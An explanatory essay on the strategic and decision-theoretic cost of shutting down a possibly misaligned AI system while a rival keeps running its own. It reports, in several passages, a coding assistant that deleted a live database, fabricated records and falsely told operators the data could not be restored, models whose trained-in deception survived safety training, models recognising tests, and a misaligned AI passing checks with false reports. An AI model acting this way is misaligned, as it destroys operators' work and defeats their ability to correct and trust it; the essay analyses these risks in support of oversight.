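# The strategic cost of shutting down a suspect AI system while a rival keeps its own running

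## What it means to stop a suspect AI system during a rivalry

Developers often stop AI systems. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers offer, documents that OpenAI retires older models after giving customers notice and time to switch. Little is at stake in these retirements. The decision is much harder when a developer has some evidence, but not proof, that its most advanced system pursues aims nobody intended, and a rival a few months behind keeps its own system running.

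If the team stops this *suspect system* and it was sound all along, the team has needlessly fallen behind its rival. Continuing to run an unsound system may leave the team with one it can no longer correct. Stopping also leaves the rival's system running, and that system may have the same fault. Governments face a similar choice, since they can order companies to stop and have rivals of their own. Some security analysts regard a one-sided halt as a form of disarmament. Others reply that a misaligned system doesn't benefit its owner, that a lead is useful because its holder can use it to be more cautious, or that stopping becomes viable only when both sides do it.

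### Misalignment and ambiguous evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system *misaligned* when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The term covers a chatbot that learned to agree with everyone because agreement earned high ratings in training, as well as a system that conceals what it is doing. The feared outcome is *loss of control*, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The report reserves this term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions for such a case: capabilities strong enough to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Misalignment accounts only for the propensity, so the same fault matters far more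 in a strong model with wide access than in a weak one.

A *warning sign* is an observation that is more likely if the system is misaligned than if it is sound. Many warning signs are weak. For example, a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software by itself, might delete files nobody asked it to delete. It may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, but it may also have misread the instructions or lost track of them, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, points out. Suppose, with invented figures, that misaligned agents do this in three sessions out of a thousand and sound but clumsy ones in two. A team that had put the chance of misalignment at 10 percent should then raise it to about 14 percent, which is a real change but does not settle whether the agent is misaligned.

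Actual incidents can be harder to interpret. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a coding assistant that in 2025 deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the data. The paper interprets the episode as a combination of deception, self-preservation and scheming. *Scheming in the wild*, by contrast, used an automated classifier that was instructed to assume ordinary error whenever it was uncertain. The fake records are harder to explain as an error than the deletion is, but a system trained to produce output that passes checks might generate them without any settled aim of its own.

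Tkeshelashvili and colleagues grade evidence for loss of control from level 0 to level 5, using a method that intelligence agencies developed to anticipate missile launches. An isolated incident in a working product belongs at level 2, while three of their indicators converging in one case is a sign of level 4. The database deletion could be placed at either level, depending on how much intent the analyst sees in it.

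Better models will not necessarily make it easier to tell whether a suspicion is justified. As systems become more competent, incompetence explains fewer of their odd actions, so a given warning sign should count for more. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a clean test result is less reassuring than it used to be.

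### The range of stops

Some measures fall short of a stop. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models already in use, lists caps on the number of prompts, blocks on particular users, limits on the tools a model can reach and limits on how far it can act alone. They keep much of the service running. Stopping proper means a deliberate halt, and it comes in several forms. (A system's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training; whoever holds them can run it.)

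| Stop | What the developer gives up | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Time, and the use of expensive chips unless other work can fill them | Yes, from the last saved copy, but not the lost weeks |
| Locking away the weights | All use of the system, including its help with the company's own research | Yes, while the stored copy is safe |
| Retraining the system | Time, computing power and perhaps some abilities | Yes, if the developer kept the original |
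| Withdrawing it from use | Revenue, and the goodwill of everyone who built on it | Technically yes, but customers may have gone elsewhere |
| Destroying the weights | The whole investment in that system | Only by training it again |

Retraining looks like a modest repair, but training a system against a warning sign may remove the sign without fixing the underlying fault. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount experiments in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively and then put them through safety training. The deception persisted, and some of the models became better at hiding it.

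The withdrawal of an AI system can be brief. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most capable systems from all users, and both were back by July 1 (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The order concerned a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and Anthropic could train a filter to block it and show that the filter worked. A team that suspects its system has the wrong aims has no comparable test for when to switch it back on. Perez finds that existing rules on stopping AI contain almost nothing about when operation may resume.

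Stopping a system by any method also requires that the developer can still reach it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system inside data centres as relatively simple, but says it may not be feasible for one that has spread across personal computers. The paper lists cutting parts of the electrical grid among the options for further research. Even a successful shutdown may come too late to help much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to, because other people and systems may already have acted on what the model produced.

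### Two rivalries, and who decides in each

Martin (2026), in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the rivalry between two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both stopped. Neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

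Executives decide whether to shut down a suspect system, though in an emergency security staff may do so. *Deployment Corrections* includes an invented scenario in which a model starts hijacking other users' requests overnight. The head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive sleeps, as a written playbook authorizes. But according to Perez, no leading developer's real safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

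The other rivalry is between states, chiefly the United States and China, where heads of government and their ministers decide whether to stop a system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American position in September 2026, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a policy institute: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Governments' legal power to stop a system is less clear. Perez finds no American law written for AI that lets the government halt a system in operation, which is why the June 2026 order took the form of an export control. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them in some circumstances, but does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

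The rivalry between companies and the rivalry between states affect each other. A government could spare its companies their dilemma by ordering all of them to stop at once, but it would then bear the whole loss against foreign rivals. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies that try to agree on a slowdown may run into antitrust law. If a single major developer stays out, almost as much risk remains as before. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to Reuters. Qi (2026) cites the Reuters reporting in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Johnson thus treats the rivalry between states as a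 reason not to impose a stop, and would leave the decision to companies that have their own reasons not to stop.

### Disarmament and stability

*Unilateral disarmament* means giving up weapons without a matching commitment from an adversary. The standard objection is that the adversary gains an advantage while conceding nothing and loses a reason to negotiate.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that even a signed AI treaty would bind only one side, because American institutions would enforce it while China's leadership would make sure that Chinese firms ignored it. It cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union as precedents. A halt without a treaty binds only one side from the start, which is why the language of disarmament is so readily applied to an AI pause. The military stakes are also real. Dodge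 and Hochberg point to an Anthropic model that by April 2026 had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

The comparison is loose, though. A dismantled missile takes a long time to rebuild, but a developer can restart a stored model quickly, so a pause is closer to taking forces off alert than to scrapping them. The developer still cannot recover the time lost during the pause. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap.

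*Strategic stability* is a condition between rival powers in which neither gains by striking first and neither feels pressed into a hurried build-up. A pause could strengthen or weaken it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a state bidding aggressively for sole dominance in AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. By their reasoning, a leader that pauses gives its rivals less cause to attack. They also hold, in a passage quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that a state losing control of its AI threatens the survival of other states too, so a rival has its own reason to want a suspect system stopped. But if the pause lasts long enough for the follower to pull far ahead, the state that paused would have the same cause to sabotage the follower.

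### What a stop costs

The *cost of stopping* is what the decision-maker loses by stopping the system. The higher this cost is, the more evidence a cautious team will want before it acts. The cost has three main parts.

Most public argument is about lost lead. A developer's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. Let G be the developer's advantage in months of research at the ordinary pace, and let s be the rival's speed as a multiple of that pace. The lead is G/s, and a stop of T months reduces it to G/s − T. If the developer has a six-month advantage and the rival works at the ordinary pace, a three-month stop leaves a lead of three months. If AI assistance has doubled the rival's speed, the lead before the stop is only three months, and the same stop eliminates it.

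Leicht and Singer report that researchers increasingly find their models helping them to build better models faster. A developer that stops using its best system loses that help, which may slow the investigation into whether the system is misaligned.

Whoever stops a system also cannot control how others interpret the decision. Investors may see lost revenue. AI stocks fell in September 2026 after company leaders called for slower development, and Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. A rival government may see weakness, or an opening to catch up. This risk grows as armed forces and security agencies come to depend on the systems, because withdrawing one then exposes a gap in a country's defences. Rivals may instead see a halt as a move against them. Chinese experts quoted by Qi interpreted the American calls for a slowdown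 as another way of holding China back.

Most of the people who lose services in a shutdown had no say in the decision. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. *Deployment Corrections* uses both cases to argue that withdrawal gets harder as more users adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses, until in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths. Switching to an older model helps only if that model does not have the same fault, which a team cannot assume until it understands the fault. In an extreme case, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes societies so dependent on AI that they can no longer collectively decide to switch it off.

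Preparation can reduce this part of the harm. Gruetzemacher recommends backup arrangements for food, medicines and electricity, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm from it will be manageable. Companies can do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping fallback systems ready and writing the right to withdraw a model into their contracts, but none of these preparations slows a rival.

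## How the cost of stopping changes the evidence needed and the value of a warning

Weather forecasters worked out a simple version of this decision. A highway department can grit a road tonight, or leave it and risk accidents if ice forms. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains the standard model, which goes back to the early twentieth century. If gritting costs C and ice on an untreated road causes a loss of L, the department should grit whenever the probability of ice exceeds C/L. Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for winter roads, so the department should grit when the chance of ice is above one in eight.

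A developer with a suspect system faces the same kind of choice, with two complications. Gritting a road removes the danger on that road, but a rival's AI system may still cause the same harm after the developer stops its own. People also disagree about whether a developer loses anything by giving up a system that really was misaligned, whereas the highway department pays for the grit whether or not ice forms.

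### Two evidence thresholds

Let p be the probability that the system is misaligned, L the harm if a misaligned system keeps running, and C the cost of stopping. Let a be the *averted share*, the fraction of the harm that stopping one's own system prevents. It is 0 if the rival's system would certainly cause the same harm anyway, and 1 if no other system could cause it.

Suppose first that the developer pays C whether or not the system is sound. Running the system brings an expected loss of pL. Stopping it brings a loss of C, plus the harm that a stop does not prevent, which is p(1 − a)L on average. Stopping is better when

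C + p(1 − a)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(aL).

The right-hand side of this rule, the fixed-cost rule, is the *evidence threshold*, the probability of misalignment above which the developer should stop. The threshold can exceed 1. With L = 100, C = 60 and a = 0.5, it is 1.2. Stopping then costs 60 and averts a loss of at most 50, so the developer should keep running the system even if it is certain that the system is misaligned.

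Now suppose that the developer loses C only if the system was sound, because a misaligned system would have been of no use to it. The expected cost of stopping falls to (1 − p)C, and stopping is better when

(1 − p)C + p(1 − a)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(C + aL).

This can be called the false-alarm rule, because stopping sets the developer back only if the alarm was false. Its threshold is below 1 whenever stopping averts any harm, and in the example it is 60/110, or about 55 percent. The choice between the rules depends on whether a misaligned system gives its owner any real advantage.

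Both rules assume that the decision-maker cares only about average losses. A government that would accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcome should set a larger L, which lowers both thresholds.

### How rivalry moves the threshold

Rivalry raises C, because a side that stops loses ground to its rival as well as revenue and service. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives illustrative figures for this loss, in which a side that holds back gets 3 units if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races.

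Rivalry also lowers *a*, because a developer with a close rival removes only its own contribution to the danger when it stops a dangerous system, while a lone developer would remove all of it. If both companies trained their systems in similar ways, the rival's may well have the same fault.

Setting L = 100 makes C a percentage of the harm. Suppose that without a rival, C = 5 and a = 1. The fixed-cost threshold is then 5 percent, and the false-alarm threshold is almost the same, at 4.8 percent. If a rival is close behind, suppose instead that C = 40 and a = 0.5. The fixed-cost threshold rises to 40/50, or 80 percent, and the false-alarm threshold to 40/90, or 44 percent. The choice between the two rules therefore matters mainly when C is large.

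These figures are illustrative and depend on L. Someone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone might set L at 10,000 on the same scale. With C = 40 and a = 0.5, the thresholds with and without a rival then both fall below 1 percent. For that person, the size of the lost lead matters little. Only a very low averted share could justify running the system, which is why so much of the disagreement is about what the rival would do anyway.

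L can also grow along with C. A more capable system is more costly to give up, but it can also do more damage. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats the choice as whether a person should delegate decisions to an agent that knows more but may have different goals, and notes that an agent with wider reach also changes which decisions there are to make. If a new model doubles both C and L, the threshold stays the same. Rivalry raises the threshold only to the extent that the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm that stopping would avert.

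### How strong the evidence must be

To apply a confidence threshold, the team has to convert the evidence it observes into a level of confidence. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds. The odds of misalignment after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is misaligned than if it is sound.

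Suppose the team starts from a *prior* (its probability before the evidence) of 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. To reach 5 percent, or 1 to 19, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49/19, about 2.6. Reaching the false-alarm threshold of 44 percent, or 4 to 5, requires a ratio of about 39, and reaching 80 percent, or 4 to 1, requires 196.

The coding agent from the earlier example deletes files in three sessions per thousand if it is misaligned and two if it is merely clumsy, so each deletion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Three independent deletions have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which would justify a stop if there were no rival. With a rival, the team would need ten deletions under the false-alarm rule and fourteen under the fixed-cost rule. In practice it would need somewhat more, because each session without a deletion is slight evidence against misalignment.

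*Signal detection theory* gives the same result in a form that separates the causes. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to describe how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. The observer can be right in two ways, with a hit or a correct rejection, and wrong in two ways, with a miss or a false alarm. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the likelihood ratio at which an ideal observer should report a signal:

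required ratio = (prior odds that there is no signal) × (what a false alarm costs) / (what a hit gains)

For a team watching an AI system, the signal to detect is misalignment, and reporting it means stopping the system. A false alarm loses C. A hit gains aL − C under the fixed-cost rule and aL under the false-alarm rule. The prior odds are always 49. Under the fixed-cost rule without rivalry, a false alarm loses 5 and a hit gains 95, so the severity of the harm lowers the required likelihood ratio to 1/19 of the prior odds. With rivalry, a false alarm loses 40 and a hit gains 10, which raises the required ratio to 4 times the prior odds. If aL falls to C or below, a hit gains nothing under this rule, so no likelihood ratio is high enough to justify stopping.

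Landy describes how airport baggage screeners have reason to demand strong evidence before raising an alarm, because bombs are very rare, but also reason to accept weak evidence, because missing one is a disaster. A team watching an AI system faces the same tension when it has no rival. A rival weakens the case for accepting weak evidence, but the rarity of the threat is still a reason to demand strong evidence. Landy also reports that people choose poor evidence thresholds when the prior is far from 50 percent, so a team that starts from 2 percent should probably calculate its threshold explicitly.

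### When a warning is worth nothing

A warning has value only if it can change a decision. Ronald Howard formalised this idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it, minus the expected result of deciding without it.

Suppose 2 percent of systems are misaligned, and a test raises an alarm for 80 percent of misaligned systems and 4 percent of sound ones. Among 10,000 systems, 160 of the 200 misaligned ones and 392 of the 9,800 sound ones trigger the alarm. An alarm therefore raises the probability of misalignment from 2 percent to 160/552, or 29 percent. A clean result lowers it to 0.4 percent.

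Without rivalry, and under the fixed-cost rule, the threshold is 5 percent. A team without the test runs the system and accepts an expected loss of 2. A team with the test stops after an alarm, which happens 5.5 percent of the time and adds 0.28 to the expected loss. The test misses a fifth of misaligned systems, which adds another 0.40. The total is 0.68, so the test is worth about 1.3.

When a rival keeps its own system running, one rule requires the team to be 80 percent sure its system is unsafe before shutting it down, and the other requires 44 percent. An alarm raises the probability to only 29 percent, so the team runs the system whatever the test shows. The test therefore has no value, although it is as accurate as before.

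Howard also calculated the value of perfect information, which he imagined as the services of a clairvoyant. No real test can be worth more than that. Without rivalry, a clairvoyant who knew whether the system was misaligned would be worth 1.9 to the team, so the imperfect test provides about 70 percent of the possible benefit. With rivalry, the clairvoyant would be worth 1.0 under the false-alarm rule and only 0.2 under the fixed-cost rule, where a 2 percent chance of misalignment is multiplied by a net gain of 10.

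Pauker and Kassirer formalised the same reasoning for doctors. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease, and testing makes sense only between them. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result would not rule out treatment. The table gives the corresponding range for the AI test.

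| Situation | Evidence threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a 2% prior | Priors at which the test can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivalry, fixed-cost rule | 5% | 2.6 | 0.3% to 20% |
| Rivalry, false-alarm rule | 44% | 39 | 4% to 79% |
| Rivalry, fixed-cost rule | 80% | 196 | 17% to 95% |

Having a rival makes the test useful to teams that were already alarmed, but no longer useful to those that had little suspicion. A team with a prior of 50 percent would stop the system without waiting for a test if it had no rival, but would need the test if it had one.

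### When rivalry makes a test worth more

Rivalry therefore does not always reduce the value of a warning. For a team with a 10 percent prior, an alarm raises the probability of misalignment to 69 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 2.3 percent. This example keeps L = 100 and a = 1 and uses the fixed-cost rule as the cost of stopping rises.

| Cost of stopping (C) | Evidence threshold | What the team does without a test | Value of the test |
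|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | Stops | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | Stops | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10% | Indifferent | 6.8 |
| 40 | 40% | Runs the system | 3.4 |
| 69 or more | 69% or more | Runs the system | 0 |

The value rises at first because, when C is low, the team uses the test to avoid needless stops. At C = 5, a team with a 10 percent prior stops the system by default. The test comes back clean 88 percent of the time, and the team then keeps the system running, which saves 4.4 on average. Some misaligned systems pass the test, at an expected loss of 2, so the net value is 2.4. As C rises, avoiding a needless stop saves more.

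Once the threshold passes 10 percent, the team runs the system by default and needs the test to find a reason to stop. Acting on alarms averts 8 units of expected harm, but the team loses C units each time an alarm sounds, which happens 11.6 percent of the time. The net value is 8 − 0.116C, which reaches zero when C is about 69.

A higher cost of stopping makes a test more valuable while the threshold for stopping is below the team's prior, and less valuable once the threshold is above it. The test is worth nothing once the threshold exceeds the probability the team would assign after an alarm.

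Richardson finds that the value of weather forecasts also peaks at intermediate cost-loss ratios. For five-day forecasts of rain over the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02, a yes-or-no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 about 40 percent of the benefit of a perfect forecast. It gave no benefit to users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. Richardson also shows that the peak comes where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate of the event. At that point, the forecast's share of a perfect forecast's value equals its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. The AI test fits this result. At C = 10, a perfect test would be worth 9. The actual test, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04, captures 0.76 of that, or 6.8.

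A falling averted share has a similar effect, but it also lowers the test's maximum value. At C = 5, reducing a from 1 to 0.5 raises the test's value from 2.4 to 3.4, because the team is no longer sure that it should stop by default. Reducing a further to 0.25 lowers the value to 1.4. When a is 0.5, the test's maximum value across all costs of stopping is 3.4, half of the earlier maximum, because stopping can avert only half as much harm.

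With both effects at full strength (C = 40 and a = 0.5), the team with a 10 percent prior must reach a probability of 80 percent before stopping under the fixed-cost rule. An alarm raises its probability only to 69 percent, which isn't enough to justify stopping, so the test is worthless. Under the false-alarm rule the threshold is 44 percent, so an alarm does justify stopping, and the test is worth about 2.6.

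Weak tests lose their value at a much lower C. Suppose a test flags 40 percent of misaligned systems and 20 percent of sound ones. From a 10 percent prior, an alarm raises the probability of misalignment to 18 percent, so with a = 1 the test becomes useless once C exceeds about 18. Most of the warning signs developers see are this weak, and a moderate rivalry makes them irrelevant to the decision.

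### Ways an ignored alarm can still matter

The result that a warning is worth exactly zero depends on some simplifications, including the assumption that the test gives only a yes or a no. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard medical model makes the same assumption, although many diagnostic tests produce a score, and that the assumption leads doctors to test too little. A doctor who sees the score can require a higher score when treatment is riskier.

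An AI developer can do the same if its test gives a score. If scores for sound and misaligned systems follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, as in Landy's standard model, an 80 percent hit rate and a 4 percent false-alarm rate put the curves' centres about 2.6 standard deviations apart. For a team with a 2 percent prior and a close rival, the best cutoff under the false-alarm rule is stricter and catches 45 percent of misaligned systems while wrongly stopping 0.3 percent of sound ones. The test is then worth about 0.3 instead of zero. Under the fixed-cost rule, the best cutoff is stricter still and catches 23 percent of misaligned systems, and the test is worth only 0.03.

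A developer would struggle to use cutoffs this strict in practice. The fixed-cost cutoff implies one false alarm in about 2,300 sound systems. Nobody has 2,300 frontier systems known to be sound, so the developer would have to infer this rate from the far tail of an assumed distribution.

The figures also assume that the system does not try to pass the developer's test. Howard noted that a source of information might be imperfect through "incompetence or mendacity or both", and a misaligned AI system may be such a source. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who uses a medical AI without knowing whether it is aligned. The designer knows that 40 percent of the population needs treatment and can check the AI's reports against that figure. A misaligned AI can escape detection by making false reports that still match the figure. If half of the misaligned systems that would have failed the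 developer's test recognise it and behave well, the hit rate drops from 80 to 40 percent. With a 2 percent prior and no rivalry, the value of the test then falls from 1.3 to about 0.6. Rivalry would compound the problem, because the developer would then need stronger evidence before stopping the system.

The two-option model also leaves out lesser measures. Suppose the developer can restrict the system's tools at a cost of 3, and this averts 30 percent of the harm even after allowing for the rival. The threshold for restricting is then 3/30, or 10 percent. An alarm that raises the team's estimate from 2 to 29 percent is far too weak to justify a stop during a rivalry, but it does justify the restriction. The test is worth about 0.3 for that purpose. A developer that prepares such measures can therefore get some use from warnings it would otherwise ignore.

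### Information about the rival

Howard's main example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest competing bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid yields an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs in advance would add 1/96, while learning the competing bid would add 27/96. The range of possible competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the bid is 27 times as valuable because the company can use it to control whether it wins. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values.

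A developer deciding whether to stop is similarly unsure whether its own system is misaligned and whether the rival's would cause the same harm. Suppose that, for the earlier team with a 10 percent prior, C = 40 and the fixed-cost rule, the averted share of 0.5 is the average of two equally likely cases. In one, the rival's system is safe and the share is 1. In the other, the rival's system is certain to do the damage anyway and the share is 0.

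The test alone is worth nothing to this team, because an alarm raises the probability that its system is unsafe to only 69 percent, and the threshold for stopping is 80 percent. Learning about the rival alone is also worth nothing, because even if the rival's system is safe, the threshold is 40 percent and the team's probability without an alarm is 10 percent. But if the team learns that the rival's system is safe and then gets an alarm about its own, the probability of 69 percent exceeds the threshold of 40 percent and the team should stop. Together the two pieces of information are worth about 1.7, but a developer that judged each separately would decline both.

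A finding can also raise the probability that the developer's own system is misaligned while lowering the averted share, a. For example, an investigation might trace the fault to a training method that both companies use, which makes the rival's system more likely to have it too. With C = 40, a fall in a from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the fixed-cost threshold from 80 to 100 percent. Stronger evidence that the problem is general therefore weakens the case for stopping alone, though it would also give the rival a reason to stop if the rival saw it and believed it.

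### Repeated and overlapping warnings

Warnings usually come in series. One alarm with a likelihood ratio of 20 cannot raise a team's estimate from 2 to 80 percent, but two independent alarms have a combined ratio of 400, enough to raise it to 89 percent. Under rivalry and the fixed-cost rule, a single test is worth zero and a pair is worth about 0.07, a third of the clairvoyant's value. Under the false-alarm rule, the pair is worth about 0.6. A team loses this benefit if it discards the first alarm because that alarm alone would not justify a stop.

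The benefit depends on the second alarm being independent of the first, and often it is not. The same staff may run both tests on the same model with similar prompts. Suppose a sound system that fails the first test has a 50 percent chance of failing the second, because whatever caused the first false alarm can cause another, while a misaligned system that fails the first has a 90 percent chance. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Together the two alarms have a ratio of 36 and raise the team's estimate of the probability that the system is misaligned to 42 percent, which is below both of its thresholds.

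*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n estimates are equally precise and each pair of errors has the same correlation, r. Together, the estimates are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, ten estimates are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 2. During a rivalry, when the team needs a great deal of evidence, adding a different kind of test may therefore be more useful than repeating the same one many times. For example, the team could combine a behavioural test with an examination of the model's internal workings, carried out by people who have not seen the behavioural results.

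False alarms create a separate problem when warnings recur. In the example without rivalry, the team is right to stop after an alarm, yet 71 percent of the systems it stops are sound. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable. They estimate that running up the hill costs the villagers $60 in lost work and that a wolf would destroy $600 of sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent, and up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false.

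The villagers stop responding, however, so Roulston and Smith let compliance depend on the threshold for issuing a warning. In their simplest version, the probability that people respond equals that threshold. When the cost of acting is very small compared with the loss, the best policy in the standard model is to warn at the slightest chance of danger, but the best threshold rises to about 58 percent once compliance is included. They note that Britain's severe weather service used 60 percent for its early warnings. In a more general version with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, warning at about 30 percent instead of 1 percent can more than halve the average expected cost. Even with the best threshold, warnings are worth less than they would be if people always responded.

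In an AI company, the safety team is in the position of the boy who cried wolf, and the executives are in the position of the villagers. Each needless stop makes the executives less willing to order another, and each does more harm to the company when a rival keeps its own system running. The safety team may react by reporting only its strongest evidence, so the executives never see weak alarms that would have been informative together. Reporting probabilities instead of alarms would avoid some of this problem, since a forecast of a 29 percent chance that a system is faulty is not discredited when the system turns out to be sound.

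The fable fits AI imperfectly. Roulston and Smith say that the relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood even for weather. Their model also averages over many storms, whereas a developer may see only a handful of serious alarms, and missing even one could cause irreversible harm.

### The incentive not to look

Tests take staff time and computing power, and they delay releases. Suppose these losses total 1 unit for the test in the example. Without rivalry, the test is worth 1.3 to a team with a 2 percent prior, so the team should run it, but with a close rival the test is worth nothing and the team should skip it. Under the fixed-cost rule, the team should turn down even a perfect test that involves the same losses, because certainty would be worth only 0.2.

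A low prior can perpetuate itself. A team with a 2 percent prior is below the range of 17 to 95 percent in which the test could change its decision, so it doesn't test, finds nothing, and keeps its estimate at 2 percent. Finding nothing is then weak evidence about the system, because nobody looked. An outsider who hears that a developer has found no signs of misalignment would need to know how much the developer stood to gain from finding them.

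In Howard's framework, free information can never make a decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore it. But a company's findings can leak or come out in a lawsuit, so a developer that expects to keep running the system whatever it finds may prefer not to have a record that it knew of a 29 percent chance of misalignment.

The developer's threshold may also be too high from the public's point of view, because most of the harm from loss of control would fall on other people. Suppose a team has a 10 percent prior and C = 40, and stopping would avert all of the harm, but the developer counts only half of that harm as its own loss. Its fixed-cost threshold is then 80 percent. An alarm raises its estimate only to 69 percent, so the test is worth nothing to it. If the public bears the whole harm and the whole cost of stopping, its threshold is 40 percent, and the same test is worth 3.4. The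 public would benefit from paying for the test, but only if the developer could be made to act on the result, for example through a stopping rule agreed before the result is known.

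## The view that stopping alone hands the lead to a rival

Anthropic had such a rule for almost two and a half years. It withdrew the rule in February 2026, arguing that the world may end up less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. People who take this view can accept that the developer's system is dangerous, but they expect a rival's system to pose the same danger anyway, by which time the developer that stopped will have lost its influence.

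In terms of the evidence threshold, proponents of this view hold that the strategic cost of stopping is high and the averted share is close to zero. Anthropic's wording implies a stronger claim. If stopping leaves the world less safe, the averted share is negative, and no probability of misalignment could justify stopping.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet those requirements. If a model in training had already reached the next level, staff would lock down its weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.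 *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement about the policy, calls the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

This rule was triggered by dangerous capabilities, such as skill at making weapons or at self-replication, and not by signs of misaligned aims. Later versions moved some way toward covering misalignment. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) would have required a written case that the company had identified the main risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

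Anthropic's 2023 text gave rivals little weight. According to a footnote, the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic allowed itself an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Later versions broadened the exception, and by 2025 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

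### The February 2026 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer contains the promise to pause whenever safeguards fall short. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still commits to keeping its existing protections regardless of competitors. Security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation to the industry.

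Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparably powerful model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot yet match them. It makes no promise to delay if rivals are close behind and careless, which is when stopping a suspect system would put a developer at the greatest disadvantage.

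Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) also states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This language first appeared in April, and Anthropic described it as mostly a clarification. It leaves the decision to the company's executives at the time.

The policy's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer contribute to safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

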